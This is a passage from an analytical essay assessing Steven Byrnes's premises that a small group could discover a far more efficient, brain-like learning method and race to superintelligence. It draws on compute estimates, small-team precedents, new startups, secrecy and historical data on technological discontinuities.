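Large training runs also make it easier to notice a strong method whose advantage grows with scale. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. A badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, so whoever tried it would still see at once that it was better. Developers with large budgets can therefore recognize some good ideas from flawed first attempts, while a group with one graphics card might need to get nearly everything right before it saw any benefit.

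Byrnes can answer that all of this evidence comes from language models, which need enormous training runs to become useful. If a brain-like system needed only 2 × 10²² FLOP in total, researchers could test it at or near full size instead of guessing how it would scale. They would then mostly avoid the difficulty of seeing large-scale gains on small hardware. But the early versions they would have to learn from could need much larger runs.

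## Whether a small group could find and use a better method

Anyone who found a far cheaper way to train AI could have made a fortune from it, and thousands of well-paid researchers have been looking for years. Their lack of success is evidence that no such method exists, or at least that it is hard to find. Byrnes associates this objection to premise 4 with Paul Christiano. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes part of it, agreeing that a potentially very profitable technology rarely arrives in a sudden breakthrough many years after it first became possible.

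He lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the torpedo bat, a reshaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025. The suitcase and the bat are weak precedents, since hardly anyone was trying to improve either. Bitcoin is a better one, because its still-unidentified inventor combined cryptographic tools that had been around for years, and the result ran on ordinary computers. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but the United States needed more than 100,000 workers to turn it into a bomb.

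Many able people can miss a simple answer for a long time. Byrnes says that causal inference confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He also thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could turn out to be short, although the conjecture remains unproved despite a $1 million prize.

The same difficulty makes any particular small group unlikely to succeed, but Premise 4 requires only one of many groups to succeed. If 5,000 groups each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the method in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would find it would be about 5%. Nobody knows the real odds, and the mathematical examples don't help us estimate them.

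Byrnes considers the cortex his best reply because it shows that researchers are still missing important ideas about learning. But we can't infer from the cortex how hard those ideas are to find. He expects the details to come quickly once somebody understands the cortex in outline, since 100,000 neuroscience papers already describe how the brain works, but the large laboratories can read those papers too.

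AI systems may also search for a better method. If the laboratories automate AI research, the companies with the most chips will be able to run the most automated researchers, and it will be much harder for a small human team to find the method first. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it and expects them to remain useful tools, like search engines or programming libraries.

### Why the laboratories might have missed it

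The laboratories have had little reason to economize on data, because they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, as Patel points out. If training costs $2 billion and people use the model for 10 billion sessions, training adds 20 cents to the cost of each session. A method that needed far less data might save most of that, but a developer that earns a dollar per session can be very profitable without it. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet before writing a decent program would never earn back the cost of that education, because one person can work on only one project at a time.

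That helps explain why a very data-efficient method could have gone unnoticed, but not why a compute-efficient one would. Developers have always been short of chips, and a laboratory that halves the computation it needs can train a better model for the same money. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies put such savings entirely into smarter models. A method that greatly reduced both data and computation would always have been worth billions to any laboratory. The laboratories are more likely to have neglected methods that save data by using more computation, which a small group would find hard to run.

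Even this neglect may be ending. According to Patel, the companies that supply expert-written training data earn billions of dollars a year, so their customers now have a strong reason to want models that need less of it. The data shortage is worse in robotics, where developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't get robots to do complicated, open-ended work. A small group with a data-efficient method might do well there, because no laboratory can make up for a poor method by collecting web text.

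### What small teams have achieved

The record contains several cases in which a small team or a modest amount of hardware produced an impressive result:

| Case | Team | Hardware for the main result | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Three people at the University of Toronto | 2 gaming GPUs for about 6 days | Frontier of image recognition |
| Transformer, 2017 | Eight authors, mostly at Google | 8 GPUs for 3.5 days | Frontier of machine translation |
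| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 200 contributors | 2,048 GPUs for about 2 months | Near the general frontier |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 200 contributors | 147,000 GPU-hours, starting from V3 | Near the frontier in mathematics and code |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, 2025 | A startup, Sapient Intelligence | 8 GPUs for about a day | Narrow puzzle tests |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | One author, at Samsung | 4 GPUs for about 3 days | Narrow puzzle tests |

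AlexNet is the best precedent for premise 4. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in a contest to label photographs, in which each program could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Specialists had some warning, since convolutional networks dated from the 1980s and a Swiss group had used similar networks on GPUs to win a contest for recognizing traffic signs in 2011.

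The three could overtake everyone with two gaming cards because nobody else was using much computation either. Running at full speed for six days, their cards could perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could do in under six hours. Grok 4's training used about 300 million times as much. The group didn't keep its lead for long. They published the method, other contestants adopted it, and Google bought their company within months.

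Discovering the Transformer also took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could do in about six days. A few outsiders with a good idea could have run those experiments, although most of the people who ran them worked at Google, one of the world's richest companies. Their design built on earlier public work on attention. Google published it, and a year later OpenAI used it for the first GPT model.

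DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the most recent example of a newcomer getting close to the frontier of general AI. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which used faster chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's run would cost about $5.6 million. According to the company's report, this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, and a company that buys its chips has to pay for them up front.

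Barnett's figures give some idea of the missing research. Five of the 17 techniques he lists for V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and the experiments in its papers on them took 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about a sixth of the compute used for V3's final run, not counting any failures the company didn't publish. Anyone could have followed DeepSeek's progress, because it published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024, a form of attention that needs less memory in May, and a way of balancing work between the experts in August, all before V3 appeared in December.

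R1 followed the same pattern. The company later put the cost of its reinforcement learning and related steps at $294,000, but R1 started from V3, and training V3 had taken 19 times as many GPU-hours as those steps. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning method almost a year earlier, in a paper on mathematics. In the company's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, whose first version had come out four months before. By then OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, so DeepSeek had nearly caught up but hadn't overtaken anyone. DeepSeek was small compared with its rivals but not in absolute terms, since its V3 training run would take ten H100s about 30 years.

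### Small networks on narrow tests

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Its designers took the idea of two linked modules, one slow and one fast, from the brain. They reported about 40% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize then tested the model on hidden puzzles, and it scored 32%, which is excellent for such a small network. OpenAI's o3 had reached 76% in December 2024.

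To find out why the network did so well, ARC Prize also replaced the two modules that imitated the brain with an ordinary Transformer of about the same size. The score fell by only a few points. Much more of the gain came from a loop in which the network repeatedly fed its answer back in and improved it. Training on altered copies of each test puzzle's own examples was also essential, and most of what the network learned applied only to the puzzles it would be tested on.

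Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps the loop without the hierarchy. With 7 million parameters, it scored about 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This is evidence that one person with four GPUs can improve on a recent method. But the model solves only the type of puzzle it was trained on. Nobody has shown that the loop would give the same advantage in a general system that can hold a conversation or write a program.

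Such claims keep appearing. Business Today's *Meet SKY 001* reports that Skyfall AI's design model scored 79.7% on one engineering-drawing task, against 79.1% for GPT-6 Astra, at half a cent per drawing instead of 75 cents. Those figures come from the company's own tests, and nobody has checked them independently. Even if they are right, they show only that a specialized model can be cheaper to run for one job, not that Skyfall has a better way of learning in general.

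### How much computation discoveries have taken

A few famous cases could be misleading, so Barnett looked at 36 techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Where the original paper gave enough detail, he added up the computation used in its experiments and recorded the speed of the chips. About half of the techniques would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer. About half would also have been possible with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2.

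At first sight this is good news for small groups, but the newer techniques cost far more than the older ones. The times below convert some of Barnett's estimates into running time at full speed, on one gaming card or on the ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use:

| Technique | Year | Computation (FLOP) | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days | 1 hour |
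| Rotary encoding of word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 weeks | 3 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | 17 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 42 years | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 62 years | 6 months |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 150 years | 15 months |

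Seven of the eight techniques from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Barnett leaves out the techniques that needed almost no computation and finds that the computation used by the rest grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while computation per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.3. If the trend continues, a typical discovery in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Researchers may have used up the ideas that need little computation, or they may just use whatever computation they have. These explanations have opposite implications for premise 4. Barnett's data can't distinguish between them, because he measured how much computation researchers used, not how much they needed. He thinks people with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of improvement.

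His totals also leave out failed experiments, the earlier work behind each idea and any later tests at larger scale. Suppose researchers had tried 100 ideas before one worked, and each took as much compute to test as the Transformer. Ten H100s could still run all the experiments in five days. If each idea took as much compute as DeepSeek's memory-saving attention, the same chips would need 50 years. A small group can therefore be wrong many times only if each test takes very little compute.

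Universities produced seven of the 36 techniques, including FlashAttention and the AdamW rule for adjusting parameters, so small groups have evidently contributed parts that the largest models now use. But each group published its method, and the large developers used it in bigger training runs than any university could afford. All 36 techniques also concern pretraining language models, and a different kind of learning algorithm might be much cheaper to test, or much harder to think of.

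Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reached a more pessimistic conclusion about small experiments. On a language model with 165 million parameters, three well-known techniques together improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.5, while published estimates for the largest advances were 10 to 50 or more. The team thinks the benefits of those advances appear only at large scale. The Transformer doesn't fit this view well, because its inventors could see its advantage on eight GPUs.

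Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both could be right, since a laboratory may not need a full-sized run to recognize a good idea but can still test far more ideas than a group with ten chips.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

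If a small group does find a better method, it still has to beat rivals with far more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone can get better performance for the money they already spend (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford to train that classifier, but a company could use the same improvements to train a much better one.

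Take a small group that can afford 10²² FLOP and a laboratory that can afford 10²⁶. The table shows how much computation each would need with the old method to get the same result:

| Situation | Small group | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 10²² | 10²⁶ |
| Only the group has a method 1,000 times as efficient | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Only the group has a method 100,000 times as efficient | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
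| Both have the method that is 100,000 times as efficient | 10²⁷ | 10³¹ |

A thousandfold improvement would be larger than the estimated gain from the Transformer at 2023 sizes, but the small group would still be behind. A 100,000-fold improvement would put the group ahead by a factor of ten until the laboratory got the method too. The laboratory would then be 10,000 times ahead again, or further ahead if the method works better at larger scale.

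The model assumes that more computation keeps producing better results. Pilz and colleagues give handwritten digit recognition as an exception. Programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better than a poor one. The puzzle tests have a similar limit because scores can't exceed 100%, and a tiny network may eventually match the largest model on them. General intelligence has no such obvious limit. If human-level learning needed little computation and more didn't help, the laboratory's chips would matter less. But Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would improve a great deal with more neurons and more speed, and that copies could share what they learn.

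Even if model performance reaches a limit, extra hardware lets a developer run more copies of its model. Pilz and colleagues think large developers could use these copies to defend against weaker actors with equally capable models. A developer with an established product may also keep its customers after others catch up. Access to data could favor either side. A small group with a data-efficient method might not need the private training material that a laboratory has spent years buying.

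A laboratory could also be slow to adopt a method that makes its earlier investments look like mistakes. It might have thousands of engineers who know how to train Transformers, and chips suited to that work. The Transformer spread quickly, but it relied on ordinary deep learning and ran well on existing chips. Rivals would have more trouble copying a method that needed different software or hardware. The small group would face the same problems, though, with fewer people to solve them.

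### The companies looking for a new method

Several new companies are betting that a better way of learning exists. Of these, Flapping Airplanes focuses most directly on data efficiency. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company puts people's advantage over AI systems in data efficiency at a factor of 100,000 to a million. It may replace gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its error. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) reports that the company raised an initial $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The company says it is concentrating on research for now.

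At $2 an hour, $180 million buys 90 million GPU-hours, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 32 times or Llama 3.1-405B nearly three times. Flapping Airplanes also has to pay salaries, but it can afford experiments that need far more than ten H100s.

Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. SSI had about 20 people when investors valued it at $30 billion, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it now has more than 50 employees and has raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. The companies haven't confirmed Nvidia's share, but they say SSI will get ten times as much computing power, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Sutskever says the research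 concerns neglected aspects of how the brain works, so SSI fairly closely matches the kind of project Byrnes has in mind.

By late July 2026, SSI had gone two years without releasing a product or giving a public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). In August, Globes reported speculation that SSI had found a way for a model to update its parameters while reading a document. The article includes no test results, and much of it relies on unnamed experts. If the speculation is correct, SSI has solved an important part of continual learning, but that alone wouldn't show that its models learn from as little data as people do.

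David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains that Silver wants systems to learn through reinforcement learning and world models, relying much less on human text. That would reduce the need for human data, but not necessarily for computation. AlphaZero, for example, used no human games but needed a great deal of self-play.

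Ineffable has prepared for large experiments. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips through Google. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had hired six more people with the title of cofounder, from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture capital firm Flying Fish. Welingelichte Kringen names AMI Labs, a company linked to Yann LeCun, among Ineffable's rivals, and says that these rivals are also receiving hundreds of millions or even billions in funding.

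These companies have few employees, but they have more money than most university departments will ever have, and they aren't obscure. Google or its parent, Alphabet, has invested in SSI and Ineffable, and Alphabet's venture arm, GV, helped lead the first funding of Flapping Airplanes, as GV's *Better Wings* describes. If one of these three makes a breakthrough, Alphabet, which owns a leading laboratory, may be among the first to hear of it.

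Experienced researchers have left good jobs to look for a new method, which is some evidence that a small team might find one. Their companies are also evidence that such a team would need more than a few chips. When Nvidia invested in SSI, Sutskever said he had research that deserved to be scaled up and that a large computer would let him do it. But companies that need a lot of money are the most likely to appear in the news. A few researchers with toy models and no investors could be making more progress without anyone reporting it.

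### What secrecy would have to achieve

A small group that found a much better method would keep its lead only while rivals lacked the method or couldn't use it. Pilz and colleagues say that unpublished advances spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and other researchers making the same discovery. To keep the method to itself, the group would have to prevent leaks and be lucky that no employee took it to a rival and no one else discovered it.

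SSI works hard to keep its research secret. It discourages employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and JNS reports that interviewees must put their phones in a box that blocks all signals. Yet according to Exame, SSI had to give Nvidia what the announcement called "rare access" to its research before Nvidia would invest. A group that needs more chips will usually have to persuade somebody that its method works. It could avoid this only if it could do everything with hardware it already owned.

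The group would also have to keep the important ideas out of its earlier papers. DeepSeek published most of its methods well before V3 and R1. Byrnes expects researchers to publish toy versions of brain-like AI early too, which would help thousands of people reach the last step at about the same time. In that case, no small group would have much of a lead unless the last step were very hard to guess.

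Rivals could learn a lot just from finding out that a new method works. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1 and published little about its training, but DeepSeek still released a similar model within months and published its method. Selling access to a new system would reveal even more. Patel argues that competitors catch up quickly through distillation, which means training on answers collected from a model's public interface. Distillation wouldn't reveal the learning algorithm, but it could help a competitor copy many of the system's skills. Keeping the system private would be safest, but then the group would earn no money from it.

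Small groups are also at a disadvantage because large developers now keep many of their advances private. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in some detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. A small group must start from public methods, so it may have to rediscover several private improvements before it can combine them with its own.

The group's chance of keeping its secret depends heavily on how long it must do so. Suppose it has ten members, and each has a 1% chance every month of giving away something essential, perhaps by changing jobs or talking carelessly. The group would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a month but only a 9% chance of keeping it for two years, the upper end of Byrnes's estimate for reaching superintelligence. It would need to keep the secret even longer if it wanted to go slowly and test its system for safety. Byrnes thinks that only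 a group with excellent secrecy and a large lead could do that, and that it would realistically gain months at best.

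## How fast a new method would advance, and who would notice

The more work remains once a small group's method starts to look impressive, the longer the group would have to keep it secret. Under premise 5, the method would pass the capability frontier within months of that point. Byrnes starts from the same point but estimates the time to superintelligence, which he thinks researchers could reach with 0 to 30 person-years of work, in at most two calendar years. Nobody can test this estimate directly. People disagree about what an unfinished version of the method could do and how often other technologies have made jumps of this size.

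### Why Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short

Language models became useful early because they imitate what people write. A model that predicts human text well can reproduce a lot of what people know, even if it could never have worked it out itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like system wouldn't have this head start. A person who hears something baffling usually asks what it means instead of just repeating it the next time a similar situation comes up. Children don't even need a language to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammatical sentences.

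Byrnes's claim about language models is well supported. Byrnes also thinks that learning by imitation naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, but this is less certain because developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer that no person has written down. The claim about brain-like systems is inferred from children, and nobody has built such a machine.

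Byrnes thinks few people would care about such a system until it could do something that language models can't. Because language models can already do a lot, it would first have to use language and do serious intellectual work. Every obstacle to superintelligence that he can imagine would also have stopped the system from getting that far, so he concludes that most of the work comes before the system looks relevant. His only evidence for this step is that he can't think of a counterexample.

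Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. Byrnes contrasts this with the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, in which, by his account, AI research takes millions of person-years to cross the same gap. At the low end of his own range, a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. He expects a run to take a couple of weeks, assuming his low figure for how much computation the brain does.

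None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort put into improving the system / difficulty of improving it

Forecasters who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that further progress will get much harder, but that automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the last stretch will be easy enough for ordinary human effort. He thinks a system that is excellent at AI research would already be excellent at figuring things out in general, so self-improvement would only shorten a period that was short anyway.

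Byrnes's estimate of two years looks short partly because he starts counting so late. He leaves out the time researchers spend on toy models, and as language models improve, a new method has to achieve more before he starts counting. His estimate could therefore be right even if the method took 20 years to develop and anybody could have followed its progress.

### AlphaZero and the human range

Byrnes bases his view of progress beyond human level on an analogy with AlphaZero, which learned entirely from self-play. Getting such a program to skilled human level took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. He expects the same of a system that reaches human understanding without copying people.

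AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the board game Go, gives this some support. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, with less than a threefold increase in computation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks this figure makes progress look faster than it was. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a bigger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels.

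Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much computation improved the program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. He puts a skilled player at two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at about 7.5. Going from the first level to the second would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation.

That may be a small step for a large laboratory and a very long one for a small group. Suppose a brain-like system reached the level of a skilled human with 2 × 10²² FLOP, Byrnes's figure for a full training run, and then improved at the rate Greenblatt estimates for Go:

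| Further computation needed | Total (FLOP) | Ten H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 6 × 10²³ | 2 years | 2 hours |
| 300 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 19 years | 17 hours |

These times assume that every chip runs at full speed and that the work divides perfectly among them. The small group could still get there sooner by improving the method, but it couldn't rely on extra training alone, as AlphaZero's developers could. Greenblatt also expects general AI to improve more slowly near the top of the human range, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times as much, for a total greater than xAI used for Grok 4.

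A more basic weakness of the analogy is that Go has a perfect simulator, in which a program can play millions of games and get the result of each one. A system learning to run a company has no such simulator, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

Whole fields have also taken much longer to cross the range of human performance than a single training run suggests. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. Its estimates for other tasks are around 50 years for chess, 20 for getting from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, and only three for getting from an untrained to a trained person's level in labeling images.

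Byrnes could say that most of those years went to methods that were never going to work. In his exchange with Greenblatt, he compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, if this comparison holds, language models would be doing a large share of human work by the time the new method arrived, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. DeepMind had Google's money and chips when it built AlphaGo. Such an advance would be fast, but it would take more resources than a small, unnoticed group would have.

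### Whether a cruder version would come first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the best-known case against a sudden jump. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slightly worse version of a remarkable technology is usually still remarkable. People would use it, and the effects would be large enough to see in economic statistics.

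World output doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period, which means growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he predicts that AI that can produce economic growth of 50% a year will come years before AI that can produce 100%.

Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably appear in a world much like today's, before anyone has deployed the new method widely. A developer that needs little computing power has little need for revenue or investors. Its engineers could spend their time making a much better version instead of preparing the current one for customers. Developers may also hold a system back because they are worried about safety or are still finding out what it can do.

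Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to a brain-like method. He expects the first versions to need far more computation than the brain, perhaps 1,000 times as much, so they would first become useful on large clusters. In his view, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The data centers built for language models would be available for that training.

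Greenblatt also thinks developers would find some use for an immature method. They could combine it with a language model or have it imitate the best human work, using perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP for the imitation alone. He doesn't accept that a simple idea takes little time to develop. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet it took years of research to get from the first ones to today's. He forecasts that takeoff would last six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade.

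Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but he doubts that the bad versions would be useful. He imagines a person with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard someone else say in similar situations. He thinks the module would get in the way of her understanding, and that imitation would hold back a brain-like system for the same reason. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, and that language models get better at many tasks by training on people's code. His argument requires only that developers find some way to use human data, whether or not the new method uses it exactly as a brain does.

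The two also disagree about whether developers could add parts of a brain-like design to existing models. Byrnes thinks AI developers already use the parts that would transfer, such as learning from rewards, and that the missing part is the cortex. Another commenter argued that evolution could only have built the brain through small improvements that were each useful, so partial copies should be useful too. A third replied that engineers also developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who took a modern one apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Similarly, researchers may not come to understand the brain's parts in the order they evolved.

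Christiano's supporters can say that developers would use a machine's advantages in size, speed and copying early, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so the system would improve gradually through the human range. Byrnes's main reply is that this would require a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He says he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

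Greenblatt does name one, which is the time it would take to make an inefficient method efficient. How long this takes depends on how quickly researchers improve it. The table applies some of the rates for language models to a method that starts out needing 1,000 times too much computation:

| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes, core learning algorithm since 2018 | 26 |
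| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining from 2012 to 2023 | 7 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 3 |
| 32 times | The rate that Byrnes's upper limit would require | 2 |

Byrnes thinks a new method would improve much faster than this. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he sides with those who think researchers quickly get close to the most efficient version of a method that their data and hardware allow. Others think thousands of person-years of small discoveries remain, which together make an enormous difference. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his view, because he estimates that the core algorithm has improved very little since 2018. He calls this weak evidence and admits that he may be misreading the history.

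The same history fits the other school's view equally well. Improvement may have been slow because researchers had almost reached the limit by 2018, or because they were far from it and had trouble finding the remaining improvements. Nobody knows how efficient a language model could be, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Byrnes argues more convincingly that small training runs would let researchers try one idea after another within days. He also estimates that engineers can speed up a careless first implementation about 20-fold on the same hardware, though later work might only triple the speed again. A 20-fold gain would reduce a 1,000-fold disadvantage to 50-fold. But training runs would be small only once the method had become efficient.

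On present evidence, the gradual view seems more likely. Byrnes is right to ask for a specific bottleneck, but his failure to find one in an algorithm that nobody has seen is weak evidence that none exists, and first versions of a technology are often inefficient. Even if the gradual view is correct, the advance might not be slow or safe. Byrnes argues that even if weaker systems spread around the world for some years, a much more capable one could still appear and outcompete them all. He thinks adding two or three intermediate stages wouldn't change this, because at least one step between stages would still be very large.

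### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the most thorough attempt to find out how often technologies advance suddenly. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, found historical data for each, and extended the earlier trend to calculate how many years early the advance came. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate that rise would have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early.

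They call a jump large if it comes at least 100 years early, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. They studied 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives, and found the following:

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

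Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps, since some events affected more than one trend. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average, but 14% of total progress.

Jumps are probably rarer than this in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts looked where jumps seemed likely. Its researchers started from about 90 suggestions of possibly sudden changes, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, with big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It also gives a guess that about four of the 50 would still have a large and robust jump after a closer look, which is 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

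Some of the clearest cases look like what Byrnes expects. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. They used a physical process no earlier explosive had used, just as a brain-like system would use a different way of learning. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance, and then years of improvement showed up at once.

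Byrnes's new method would follow the same pattern if it improved for years without doing anything that language models couldn't already do. Nobody could have predicted the crossing from the record of earlier crossings, but anyone who tracked how far planes could fly would have seen it coming. Whether outsiders would notice a new learning method in time likewise depends on whether they measure its gradual improvement, and not only whether it can do something language models can't.

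AI Impacts found 32 large jumps in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but none in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. Six trends are too few to prove that jumps are rarer in the second kind. General intelligence seems closer to that kind, since a system needs many abilities to be useful, and a weakness in one can limit the rest.

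Neither of the AI trends in the study contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet didn't count as a jump either, when measured against the previous two years of the contest it won. Yet its three inventors overtook all their rivals and changed the field. An improvement can therefore be sudden enough to satisfy premise 5 but too small to count as a jump in the study. The rarity of large jumps is better evidence against Byrnes's leap to superintelligence than against a newcomer getting a year or two ahead.

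AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the chance of any particular large jump quite low if nothing special is known about the technology. It reviews arguments that human-level AI would be different and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so."

### A target that keeps moving

A newcomer has to pass the best systems that exist when its own is ready. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year.

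If that continues for two more years, the frontier will rise by another 28 to 30 points, to between 195 and 197. GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4. A group that started today and took two years to match Astra would therefore be further behind the frontier than GPT-4 was behind GPT-5.

The index is a limited guide here because it measures how well systems do on tests chosen with language models in mind. A brain-like system might know little at first but learn very quickly, and Byrnes cares much more about how well a system learns than about what it already knows. The frontier's continued advance matters most for a newcomer whose method is better but not overwhelmingly so, and it would matter little if the method led to superintelligence within two years.

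In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers both how soon a new method might arrive and who would benefit. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. One version gives this chance that the next breakthrough comes within t years, if T years have passed since the last one:

t / (T + t)

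He dates the Transformer to 2017, nine years ago. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. These estimates are very rough, since each relies on a single waiting time and depends on what counts as a breakthrough. But they do show that human-level AI isn't necessarily far away, even if it requires a new method.

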